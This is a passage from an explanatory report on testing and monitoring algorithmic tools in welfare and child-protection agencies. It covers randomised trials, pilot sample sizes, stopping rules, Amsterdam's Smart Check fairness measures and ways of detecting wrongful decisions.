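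Even a well-run trial has mishaps. The partner that ran the tool made a coding error, so in a small subset of cases the chance of getting the tool depended on the number of siblings, and the analysis had to correct for this. The tool was also available for 80 children in the comparison group because the makeup of their families had changed. For 11 percent of the children in the tool group, workers tried to see the score but found it temporarily unavailable. This accident turned out to be helpful, because those children did no better than the comparison group, as one would expect if the score itself made the difference.

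The other trial took place in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months to test the effect of giving supervisors a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

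Children seemed to fare better in both trials, but staff responded differently. The agency in Northampton did more for children with high scores, while the one in Colorado did not. The outcomes also differ. Whether someone reports a child again depends partly on who sees the child, and a foster placement changes that. Grimon and Mills found no clear effect on repeat reports in Colorado and consider them a noisy measure of a child's welfare. An increase in foster-care placements helps if those children were in danger, but does serious harm if they were not.

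Both trials tested a score that staff could disregard, so they do not show what would happen if an agency made investigation compulsory above some score or let the model decide alone. Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm alone made decisions, for legal and practical reasons. They estimated from the data that such decisions would have been worse.

### Choosing what to randomise

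The unit of randomisation is whatever is assigned to a group by chance, such as a claim, household, caseworker or office. In Colorado it was the household. Siblings share a home and usually a decision, so it would make little sense to show the score for one and hide it for another. A household also stayed in its group when someone reported it again. A separate trial of a similar tool in another agency randomised by team and day, so a family that was reported again could switch groups, which made the groups harder to compare.

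Claimants come back, so a benefits agency faces the same problem and should usually randomise people or households instead of single claims. The reason to randomise caseworkers is that using the tool in the morning may change how a caseworker decides claims without it in the afternoon. If staff learn from the tool, the comparison group also benefits and the trial understates the effect. The Colorado teams handled both groups. Grimon and Mills found no signs of such learning, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

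Assigning larger units requires a larger sample. Claims that one caseworker decides tend to resemble each other, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 claims from 50 caseworkers. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per caseworker and ρ (rho) measures how alike one caseworker's claims are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 50 claims per caseworker and a ρ of only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so the trial needs to be about twice as large.

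### When staff ignore the tool

A Swiss trial gave randomly selected caseworkers access to a tool that suggested the most suitable employment programme for each jobseeker. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the caseworkers largely ignored it. Such a trial provides good evidence about whether staff will use a tool, but very little about whether its suggestions are good.

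A trial needs many more cases when staff rarely use the tool. If they act on it in one case in five, its average effect shrinks to a fifth, and the trial needs 25 times as many cases because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. In Colorado, where use was high, the estimated reduction in harm was 0.05 standard deviations for all children whose team could see the score and 0.07 for those whose team looked at it.

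A pilot may find no extra wrongful adverse decisions only because caseworkers ignored the tool's output. If managers then tell everyone to use the tool, the pilot's result no longer applies. An agency should therefore log whether staff opened the output and whether they followed it.

### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose the imagined agency wants to know whether a new system raises its rate of wrongful adverse decisions above the normal 4 percent. Two conventions set the size of the trial. A significance level of 5 percent means that, if the system makes no difference, the trial will wrongly report one 5 times in 100. A power of 80 percent means that, if there is a real change of the size in question, the trial will detect it 8 times in 10. The number of cases in each arm (the group with the tool, or the group without) is then

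$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is the normal rate, $p_2$ is the higher rate the agency wants to be able to detect, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two conventions. For a rise from 4 to 6 percent, the bracket is 0.0948 and the denominator is 0.0004, which gives about 1,860 cases per arm.

The cases themselves are easy to find, since the agency receives that many in a day or two. The scarce resource is expert time, because someone has to re-decide every claim in both arms to see which decisions were wrong. At the agency's usual pace of 200 a week, the figures look like this:

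| Rise to detect | Cases per arm | Weeks of expert checking | Extra wrongful decisions in the arm with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 8% | 550 | 6 | 22 |
| 4% to 6% | 1,860 | 19 | 37 |
| 4% to 5% | 6,740 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 235 | 24 |

Halving the difference a pilot is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Rare harms require even more cases. If a system doubled the frequency of a disastrous outcome from 1 claim in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the agency would need 23,500 cases per arm and four and a half years to detect the change. A pilot of ordinary size that finds no increase in a rare harm therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the system makes that harm more common.

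The last column assumes that the agency uses the tool only on claims that experts will check. If the agency used it on half of all claims for the same 19 weeks, the tool would process 95,000 claims. A rise in the error rate from 4 to 6 percent would then mean 1,900 extra wrongful decisions instead of 37, and the agency would learn no more about that rate. A live pilot should therefore include no more claims than the agency can check.

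### Deciding beforehand when to stop

Once a pilot is running, the people in charge have reasons to keep it going. They have spent money and made promises, and they can dismiss any bad week as a teething problem. The agency should therefore write down, before the first case, what would end the pilot, who has the authority to end it, and the date it will end regardless.

The imagined agency could base one stopping rule on the error rate. Experts re-decide 100 claims a week from the arm with the tool, and after four weeks they count the wrongful adverse decisions among the 400. At the normal rate of 4 percent, they would expect to find 16. If the agency stops the pilot at 26 or more, it has about a 1 in 100 chance of stopping a system with the normal error rate and nearly a 9 in 10 chance of stopping one that has doubled it.

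The stopping rule has to specify how many times analysts will test the results. If they ran a test at the 5 percent level every week for ten weeks and stopped at the first significant result, they would halt a harmless tool almost one time in five. Analysts may also be tempted to end the trial early and declare success after a few good weeks, when the favourable gap may still be due to chance.

Some events should stop a pilot without a statistical test, such as discovering that the system has been applying last year's income limit. The pilot should also have a rule for low use, because the agency learns little from a trial that staff ignore, and claimants are still exposed to risk.

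"No significant difference" is a poor definition of success, because a small enough trial will nearly always produce that result. The agency could instead require the confidence interval to exclude any rise of more than one percentage point.

### Consent, notice and the American exemption

Public bodies can ask people for consent, as medical trials normally do, when the tool offers something optional, such as a chatbot or a faster route to approval. This is harder when the tool picks people for checks, because those with something to hide would be the first to decline, and the agency would learn little about its real caseload from the remaining volunteers. In the Colorado county, families whom the teams decided not to visit often never learned that anyone had reported them, so asking for their consent would itself have been intrusive.

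Where consent is impractical, the agency can still publish the pilot's plan and tell people in their decision letter that a tool was used. It can also have an expert re-decide each adverse decision before the letter goes out, and continue payments in the meantime, so that it can count wrongful decisions without imposing them on anyone. However, caseworkers who know about the second check may become careless, so the results could look worse than they would in ordinary use.

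US federal rules treat pilots more leniently than full use. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21, sets minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems with significant effects on people's access to public services. It exempts pilots from those practices on four conditions. In outline, they are:

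- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it and keeps a central record of it.
- People can opt in and receive proper notice, where possible.
- The agency still applies the minimum practices wherever practicable.

There is a good argument for some exemption, because an agency cannot produce evidence of how a tool performs in live use before using it live. A rule that required such evidence first would prohibit even careful trials. But two of the conditions apply only as far as is possible or practicable, and the agency running the pilot decides how far that is. A cap on the number of people affected, or a stop criterion set in advance, would leave the agency less discretion.

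### "Hurt first, fix later"

The sharpest objection to live pilots is that they use claimants as test subjects, a phrase that comes from Agerbak, the policy lead at Public Law Project. She wrote that the British government's "test and learn" approach was another way of saying "hurt first, fix later". She was writing about the regulation of AI in general, but her argument also applies to pilots. A public authority can take away a person's income, liberty or children, which no firm can do, and many of the people it experiments on are too poor to absorb even a temporary mistake. Her example was the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, in which wrongful fraud accusations ruined families and helped to bring down a government.

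One reply is that existing practice also harms people, and nobody measures that harm. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that nearly half of denials in the US food-aid programme in 2023 involved an improper decision or inadequate notice. During much of 2020, more than a third of applicants for unemployment insurance waited over a month for their benefits. Ho and colleagues argue that American law already favours testing. When courts decide what procedure a person is owed, they weigh the risk of wrongly depriving that person of a benefit. An agency cannot know whether staff or software poses the greater risk unless it evaluates both. On this view, adopting an untested system would probably breach due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

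The reply is an argument against assuming that doing nothing is safe and against launching a system for everyone at once, but it doesn't justify every pilot. If an agency skips the shadow run and a broken data feed comes to light only when it affects live claimants, the agency has hurt people to learn something it could have learned without hurting anyone. A pilot with no comparison group is also hard to justify, because it exposes people to risk and may teach the agency nothing. Agerbak's objection is also about who is harmed. Even a well-designed trial that detects a rise from 4 to 6 percent produces about 37 extra wrongful decisions, unless experts catch them first. The agency knows which claims it checked, so it can find those people and repay them without waiting for an appeal.

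### The Universal Credit test

DWP's test of an AI model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for review raises many of these questions at once. The department calls these checks Targeted Case Reviews. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports more than 1 million reviews between 2022 and March 2025, with expected savings of over £1 billion, and a target of 5,930 full-time reviewers, some of them working for an outside contractor. That is roughly £1,000 of expected savings per review.

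IBTimes UK reported on 19 November 2026 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says staff will make all the decisions in the live test. Researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. In *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026), the National Audit Office approved of the department's habit of testing and refining new ideas before expanding them, but also wanted it to apply good practice more consistently.

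Staff control over the final decision protects claimants from wrongful cuts, but not from unnecessary reviews, which can themselves be an ordeal. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes the effect of repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. This is one account, and it doesn't show that a model selected her claim, but it illustrates why the test should count each review of a correct claim as a harm, as well as counting the money recovered.

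DWP already has a design that would suit this test. For Universal Credit advances, it mixes low-risk requests with high-risk ones and hides the scores from staff. It could likewise mix claims the model selects for review with claims drawn at random, without telling reviewers how each was selected. If 20 percent of the random claims and 30 percent of the model-selected claims were incorrect, about 290 reviews of each kind would be enough to detect the difference at the usual 80 percent power. A service that has completed a million reviews could do that many in days. Testing whether the model treats disabled claimants or different ethnic groups fairly would take far more reviews, and the department would need to know which claimants belong to each group.

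## How pilot and audit evidence compare

Amsterdam tested its welfare model Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) on old records, then on recent applications without consequences for the applicants, and finally on live ones. The model screened new applications and picked out those to investigate, a job that caseworkers had done until then. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

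Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that had examined Rotterdam's model, ran an outside audit alongside these tests. It asked for the code and documents in January 2023, and the city handed them over at once. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. It required some trust, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but the totals covered eight demographic splits at all three stages.

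### Old cases, then recent ones

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of known addresses, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age.

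More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7 percent of people. This is the selective labels problem again, since the training cases were people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. The difference in rates also changes what a score means. Suppose a score of 0.56, or odds of 56 to 44, was accurate for a group in which half deserved investigation. If only 7 percent of ordinary applicants deserve investigation, those odds must be multiplied by 7/93, which gives a probability of about 9 percent. A cut-off that looks strict on the training cases could therefore send many sound applications to investigators.

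In the second stage, the pre-pilot, the city ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022, and experts re-investigated the ones it flagged. By the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30 percent more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

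The team responded by reweighting the training data. It gave past cases that had deserved investigation less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between the "worthy" label and traits common among non-Western applicants. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

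### Three measures of a wrongful flag

Whether the first version of the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on what one divides the wrongful flags by. Lighthouse Reports published percentages for that version, from which one can work out what happened to 1,000 applicants of each kind:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and deserved investigation | 209 | 354 |
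| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, and did not deserve investigation | 393 | 226 |
| Not flagged, but deserved investigation | 261 | 243 |

The **false positive share** is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. The **false positive rate** divides the same number by the people who did not deserve investigation, and the **false discovery rate** divides it by the people the model flagged.

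| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch applicants |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch applicants |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch applicants |

So a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in the application was far more likely to get a flag than a Dutch applicant in the same position, yet a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often mistaken. Both statements are true of the same model. They can diverge because the data labelled 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants as deserving investigation and only 47 percent of the Dutch ones. If $p$ is that percentage, and the hit rate is the share of deserving cases that the model flags, then

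$$\text{false positive rate} = \text{hit rate} \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{false discovery rate}}{1-\text{false discovery rate}}$$

If both groups had a hit rate of 50 percent and a false discovery rate of 36 percent, the false positive rate would still be about 25 percent for Dutch applicants and 42 percent for the others, because $p$ differs. Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. That goes slightly further than the formula allows, because a model that made fewer mistakes overall could narrow several gaps at once. But no imperfect model can make the hit rate and both error rates equal while $p$ differs between the groups.

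Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a reasonable aim, and an agency can calculate the share after checking only the flagged cases. To calculate the false positive rate, it must also know which unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong. But the false positive rate is the relevant figure for an applicant who has done nothing wrong, and by that measure the non-Dutch disadvantage was 70 percent, compared with 30 percent by the false positive share.

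All three measures also depend on caseworkers' judgments about which cases deserved investigation. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the 354 "deserved" flags were also wrongful, and the model treated that group worse than any row in the table shows.

The reweighting had side effects, as one would expect from its formula. It closed most of the gap in wrongful flags between nationalities but widened the gap in false discovery rates. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this disparity also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing one characteristic would not protect people who combine several, such as migrant women.

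These measures also cannot determine whether a system is lawful. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Dutch human rights institute, concludes that they are never enough on their own to detect discrimination. Under Dutch law, a neutral-looking practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group is still legal if it serves a legitimate aim by suitable and necessary means. A court has to judge this in context, considering factors such as how serious the consequences of selection are and how easily people can object.

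### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 incoming applications in live use from June to August 2023 (from April, according to the city's own summary). An investigator could now ask a flagged applicant for bank statements, summon them to a meeting or visit their home, and payments could be late in the meantime.

The model flagged more people than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants.

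A pilot of this size could raise a serious suspicion of a gap between the sexes, but it was too small to measure the 22 percent gap well. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the shares were 20 and 24.4 percent, it would arise about one time in thirty. Gaps affecting smaller groups would have been even harder to assess.

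The city's summary on its research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that in the final evaluation the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' account, in which investigations increased and the proportion that were justified barely changed, so needless investigations must also have increased. The city and the journalists may have counted at different points in the process or compared the pilot with different periods.

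A parallel group would have settled the matter, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city had no comparison from the same months. In the Pulitzer Center version of the story, however, a human reviewed the same applications at the start. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry on the tool, describes an enforcement officer checking each flag after the model had made it, which may have been the review in question. Such a check is useful to applicants, but it is not an independent second screening, and an officer who knows that the model has flagged a case may be slower to call the flag a mistake.

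The city could have kept the comparison by sending a random half of the applications through the old process. If each half had 800 applications and caseworkers flagged 7 percent, the city would have had an 80 percent chance, the usual standard, of detecting a rise to 11 percent.

The city also could not establish why the results had worsened. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low because the training cases were so unlike ordinary applicants. That would explain the extra flags and would have been easy to fix, but it does not readily explain why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the 2023 applicants may have differed from those of 2021, officers may have judged live cases differently from the experts in the pre-pilot, and chance may have played a part. The pilot changed several of these things at once, so its results fit more than one explanation.

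### The decision to end it

In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to stop the project. He argued that the tool carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. Members of the project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April.

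No trial can provide certainty. A bigger pilot would have narrowed the margin of error around each gap, but not to zero, and the caseworkers would also have failed a test that required certainty. The city went back to them even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". Criteria set before the pilot, such as a maximum gap between groups and a required improvement on the caseworkers, would have given the alderman a fairer basis for the decision. On the published results, the decision might well have been the same, since the model had also failed to reduce investigations.

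Amsterdam spent roughly €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte, against projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Governments rarely end such a project and publish the evidence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems, most of them for policing or military use, in countries ranging from the United States to China, and found that Smart Check was the only one that officials had formally dismantled.

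### Four kinds of evidence side by side

Smart Check's pre-pilot was close to a shadow run, except that it used applications the city had already received. The table also includes the randomised trial, which Amsterdam did not attempt.

| | Retrospective audit | Shadow run | Live pilot | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on staff behaviour | Visible only if staff already used the tool | Not visible | Visible, but hard to attribute to the tool | Measured, if staff use the tool |
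| Effect on people's lives | Hard to separate from other causes | None to measure | Early signs and individual cases | Measured |
| Rare harms | Best, with years of cases | Fair, if it covers the whole caseload | Poor | Poor |
| Slow drift | Good, but late | Good, if it keeps running | Poor | Poor, unless it lasts a year or more |
| Group differences | Good, if outcomes and group data are reliable | Good, if experts re-decide enough cases | Weak for small groups | Weak for small groups |
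| Cost | Expert time and access to records | Expert time and a live data feed | Training, supervision and expert time | The same, plus a longer run and careful design |
| Independence | Highest, since outsiders can do it | Low, since the agency runs it | Low, since the agency runs it | Better, if outside researchers fix the plan in advance |
| Exposure of claimants | None | None, if the output stays hidden | Everyone in the pilot | Everyone in the group with the tool |

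Pilot and audit evidence overlap in practice, because a pilot leaves records that an outsider can audit. The finding about parents came from Lighthouse Reports' tests on the city's data, and a city spokesperson confirmed that the city's own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. An agency planning a pilot can prepare for an outside audit from the start by keeping the scores, model versions and outcomes in a form that others can re-examine.

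A pilot is also supposed to end on a date when somebody must decide whether to continue, whereas an audit can find fault with a live system and leave it running. In May 2025, the Dutch national audit office found serious shortcomings in a model that picks out parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The model is meant to help the benefits agency offer these parents help, but the auditors feared that notes from conversations with them could reach fraud investigators. The agency was still using the model in December 2026, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). A pilot's end date only helps if the agency keeps to it, though. A question in the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked why Rotterdam's fraud project still had pilot status after four years of growing use.

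### Do only live trials count?

People who favour live trials can cite Smart Check, which passed its tests on past data after reweighting but gave disappointing results as soon as it was used on new applicants. A team that adjusts a model until it passes a test can no longer rely on that test, because the adjustments may not suit the next batch of cases. The Data Foundation, an American non-profit, draws a similar lesson from Michigan's false fraud accusations, arguing that the state's system had undergone some testing but that nobody had evaluated its effects on people. The Colorado child-protection trial also detected changes in how staff chose families to visit, which no file could have shown.

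This argument is strong on effects on staff and claimants but weaker on faults in the model. To learn that Smart Check flagged too many people, the city needed new applications and a count of the flags. A shadow run in the summer of 2023 would have supplied both without any applicant being investigated. Experts could have re-decided a random sample of those applications to look for the reversed bias. Michigan's experience also supports both sides, since anyone reading the program's rules could have seen that it treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

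Good and bad pilot results deserve different weight. Sceptics say that pilots make systems look better than they are, because staff know they are being watched and have just been trained, the developers are easy to reach, and the pilot ends before anyone grows bored or careless. If a system fails under these conditions, that version is unlikely to do better once the extra attention stops, although a repaired version might. A success leaves open how the system will perform in its second year. Extra attention does not guarantee a good result, however. Amsterdam's pilot went badly even though the city had written instructions against relying too heavily on the model, trained its staff and promised close monitoring.

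Short pilots are also bad at detecting gradual decline. Suppose the imagined agency's rate of wrongful adverse decisions starts at 4 percent and rises by a quarter of a percentage point each month. Experts who re-decide 1,000 cases at the start would expect to find 40 wrongful decisions. Three months later, they would expect about 48 in another 1,000 cases, a difference chance could easily produce. After a year they would expect about 70, a difference chance would rarely produce. An audit of the year's decisions would detect the increase, and so would a year-long pilot, but by then the agency would have made thousands of extra wrongful decisions.

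### Matching the evidence to the claim

To show that its system makes fewer mistakes than staff, an agency needs to have both assess the same cases, or randomly divide cases between them, and have experts determine which decisions were correct. Amsterdam did something like this in the pre-pilot but dropped it in the live pilot. Showing that people are better off with the system requires a randomised trial, or at least a staggered roll-out.

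To test whether a system treats groups equally, an agency first has to specify a measure of equality, because the result can depend on which one it uses. Smart Check's first version favoured different groups on different measures. The agency then needs reliable outcome data for enough people in every group, including some the system did not select. A year of records, with experts re-deciding a random sample of cases, will usually provide better evidence than a three-month pilot. Records are also the best place to look for a harm that affects one claim in several thousand.

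Some objections apply however well a system performs. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, asked the city to stop the project in March 2022, before any live use. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that running everyone's personal data through a model to find them was disproportionate. Even a perfect pilot would not have settled whether this was proportionate, which politicians have to decide.

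The pilot also did not test whether the agency can stop the system in time. Groot Wassink decided in November not to restart it, but the live run was over by September according to the Algorithm Register, so nobody had to halt a system in the middle of a working day and find staff for its cases. The caseworkers had also done the screening themselves only a few months earlier. After five years with the model, there might be fewer of them, and they might be out of practice.

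If a circuit breaker never has to operate, neither a pilot nor ten years of audited records can show whether it was connected. Even one or two real halts would prove little. A breaker that works only one time in four would still stop two faults out of two about 6% of the time, and a halt that returns a pilot's hundred or so applications a week to staff is little evidence that the same would work for 10,000.

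## Choosing what to monitor and finding out which decisions were wrong

An agency can halt a faulty system only if it notices the fault, and testing before launch does not guarantee that. During the pandemic, Wisconsin used a machine-learning tool to help clear a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims. The tool either lifted a hold (a block on payment because of doubts about eligibility) or left it for staff. Ho and colleagues report that state auditors found the department had tested the model at the start but had no proper procedure for monitoring its accuracy afterwards. Over six months of use, the projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5 to 26.8 percent. The department rejected continued testing, apparently because it thought the auditors wanted it to retrain the model, which measuring errors does not require.

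### Eight signals, from fastest to slowest

| Signal | How soon | What it catches | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| System health | Minutes | Outages, slow responses, lost files | A system can run smoothly while refusing the wrong people |
| Input data | Hours | Broken feeds, altered forms, a new mix of claimants | Many changes are harmless, and a wrong value can look normal |
| Distribution of outputs | A day | Sudden jumps in refusals or flags | Errors in opposite directions cancel out |
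| Staff overrides | Days | Mistakes that a caseworker can see from the file | Staff may approve everything, or distrust a good tool |
| Reference sample | A week or two | Any wrongful decision that the file can expose | Small samples vary by chance |
| Complaints | Weeks | Confusing letters, missing payments | People cannot complain about errors they don't know of |
| Appeals upheld | Months | Misread rules and evidence | People who give up do not appear in the figures |
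| Later outcomes | Months or years | Debt, eviction and other lasting harm | Many other things also cause them |

Suppose the imagined agency receives claimants' weekly earnings from the tax office, and one night the feed switches to monthly figures. The servers still run normally and no fields are empty, so system health checks would not detect the problem. But claimants would appear to earn about four times as much, so a daily check of median income would reveal the fault the next morning.

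Monitoring the distribution of outputs is almost as quick. Say the agency refuses 20 percent of claims, or 400 a day. If an update doubles wrongful refusals from 4 to 8 in every 100 claims and changes nothing else, refusals rise to 480 a day. Chance alone rarely moves the daily count by more than about 36, so the increase is clear on the first day, when a reference sample would show almost nothing. However, a factory closure or a new benefit rule can also change the refusal rate. And if the update wrongly refuses 80 valid claims a day but approves 80 invalid ones that the agency used to refuse, the total stays at 400.

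Override data are more useful if the agency records who made each override. Ho and colleagues report that a subcontractor in Ohio ran an illicit sideline removing fraud flags from unemployment applications, which she advertised on Instagram. Counting overrides per person could have exposed her, even if the overall rate hardly changed.

Upheld appeals are an unreliable measure of quality, even though someone independent has looked at each case, because a low appeal rate may only mean that people gave up. Michigan, for example, reversed most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. At the imagined agency, suppose that 1 in 10 of the 400 people wronged each week appeals and wins. If a longer appeal form halves the share who do so, upheld appeals fall from 40 to 20 a week, although the agency makes as many wrongful decisions as before. Ho and colleagues also doubt that individual appeals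 do much to improve accuracy across a whole system.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Delayed labels, which are outcomes that become known long after the decision, can make a worsening system look as if it is improving. In four weeks, the imagined agency makes 1,600 wrongful adverse decisions, of which 160 eventually lead to successful appeals. Suppose 5 percent of those appeals are decided within one month, half within three months and 90 percent within six. A fault then doubles the error rate.

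| Decisions made | Upheld after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| In four weeks before the fault | 8 | 80 | 144 |
| In four weeks after the fault | 16 | 160 | 288 |

Upheld appeals should be compared between decisions of the same age. An analyst who counts all the appeals upheld so far might find 144 against decisions from six months ago and 16 against last month's, and wrongly conclude that the system had improved enormously. At one month, the comparison is 16 against 8 for earlier decisions at the same age, a difference that chance could produce. At three months it is 160 against 80, which is conclusive, but by then the fault has caused about 4,800 extra wrongful decisions. A backlog at the tribunal could hide the increase for even longer.

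### How a system changes its own results

A system's actions also affect the outcomes by which people judge it. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes this feedback in health apps that learn while in use. One of them, HeartSteps, decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. The suggestion can change how much the user moves, and the app bases its next decisions on that movement.

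Acting on a good prediction can make it look wrong. Suppose a model picks out 100 tenants at risk of eviction, 40 of whom would be evicted without help. Caseworkers help all 100, and only 10 are evicted. The model now appears to have been wrong about 90 people, and a new version trained on these records would rate similar tenants as fairly safe.

A wrong fraud flag can look right if the person flagged doesn't contest it. Ho and colleagues report that California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a vendor's software had marked as potentially fraudulent, and 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate. Some of the other 500,000 may also have been legitimate. If claimants had to respond to clear their claims, some honest people may have given up, and a careless analyst would count their claims as correctly flagged.

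An agency could measure these effects by withholding the system's action in a few randomly chosen cases. This is acceptable when the action is an unnecessary investigation, but much harder to defend when it is help with the rent.

### Drawing a reference sample

A reference sample avoids much of this trouble because experts give their answer within days, and that answer does not depend on whether the claimant appealed, moved away or gave up. The sample also includes claims that the system passed, so selective labels do not distort it.

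The agency should draw the sample by computer from every claim it closed that week, including approvals, withdrawals and claims that lapsed because the claimant did not reply. A sample without the lapsed claims would miss faults like Michigan's, which affected people who had not returned a questionnaire.

As in an audit, experts should see only the file as it stood on the day of the decision. Someone has to remove the system's output, the original decision and any remarks in the notes that reveal either.

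One expert is enough for a rule with a single right answer, such as an income limit. Where the rules leave room for judgement, such as whether someone had good cause to leave a job, two experts should decide separately, and their disagreements should be reported. If both experts reject the original decision in 5 of 200 claims and only one rejects it in another 6, the error rate is between 2.5 and 5.5 percent, before any allowance for chance. A third expert can settle the disputed cases.

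As in an audit, the experts can't see facts that are missing from the file. If the system's flags prompt staff to request extra documents from some claimants, the experts will have more information about those cases than about the rest. The experts also can't tell from the sample what happened to people afterwards, so the agency still needs to track outcomes.

### What 200 cases can show

In a normal week, the experts find about 8 wrongful adverse decisions in 200 claims. The Wilson formula, a standard method that works well with small counts, gives the 95 percent interval:

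$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the error rate in the sample, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96. With $\hat p$ at 0.04 and $n$ at 200, the interval runs from 2.0 to 7.7 percent. Across 10,000 claims a week, that is 200 to 770 wrongful decisions.

| Cases checked | Errors found | 95 percent interval |
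|---|---|---|
| 20 (a tenth of one week's sample) | 1 | 1 to 24% |
| 200 (one week) | 8 | 2 to 8% |
| 800 (four weeks) | 32 | 3 to 6% |
| 2,000 (ten weeks) | 80 | 3 to 5% |

A group that makes up a tenth of claimants contributes about 20 cases a week. At an error rate of 4 percent, the experts will find no errors in that group in 44 weeks out of 100. If the error rate doubles, they will still find none in 19 weeks out of 100. A week without errors is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low, since 0 errors in 20 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as 16 percent. The agency can pool ten weeks of results, but a fault could then cause harm for ten weeks before it is detected. Alternatively, the agency can draw extra cases from the group and give them less weight in the overall rate.

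The agency can also learn more about wrongful refusals from 200 cases by including more refusals in the sample. If it refuses 20 percent of claims, a plain random sample would contain only about 40 refusals. With 150 refusals and 50 approvals, the experts would expect to find 30 wrongful refusals, and the interval for the overall rate would narrow to between 3 and 5.5 percent. However, the estimate of wrongful approvals would be much rougher.

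### A fairness rule as a running check

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool that turns a definition of fairness into a check on each decision as it arrives. The user writes the rule in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. One rule compares how often two groups receive a particular decision:

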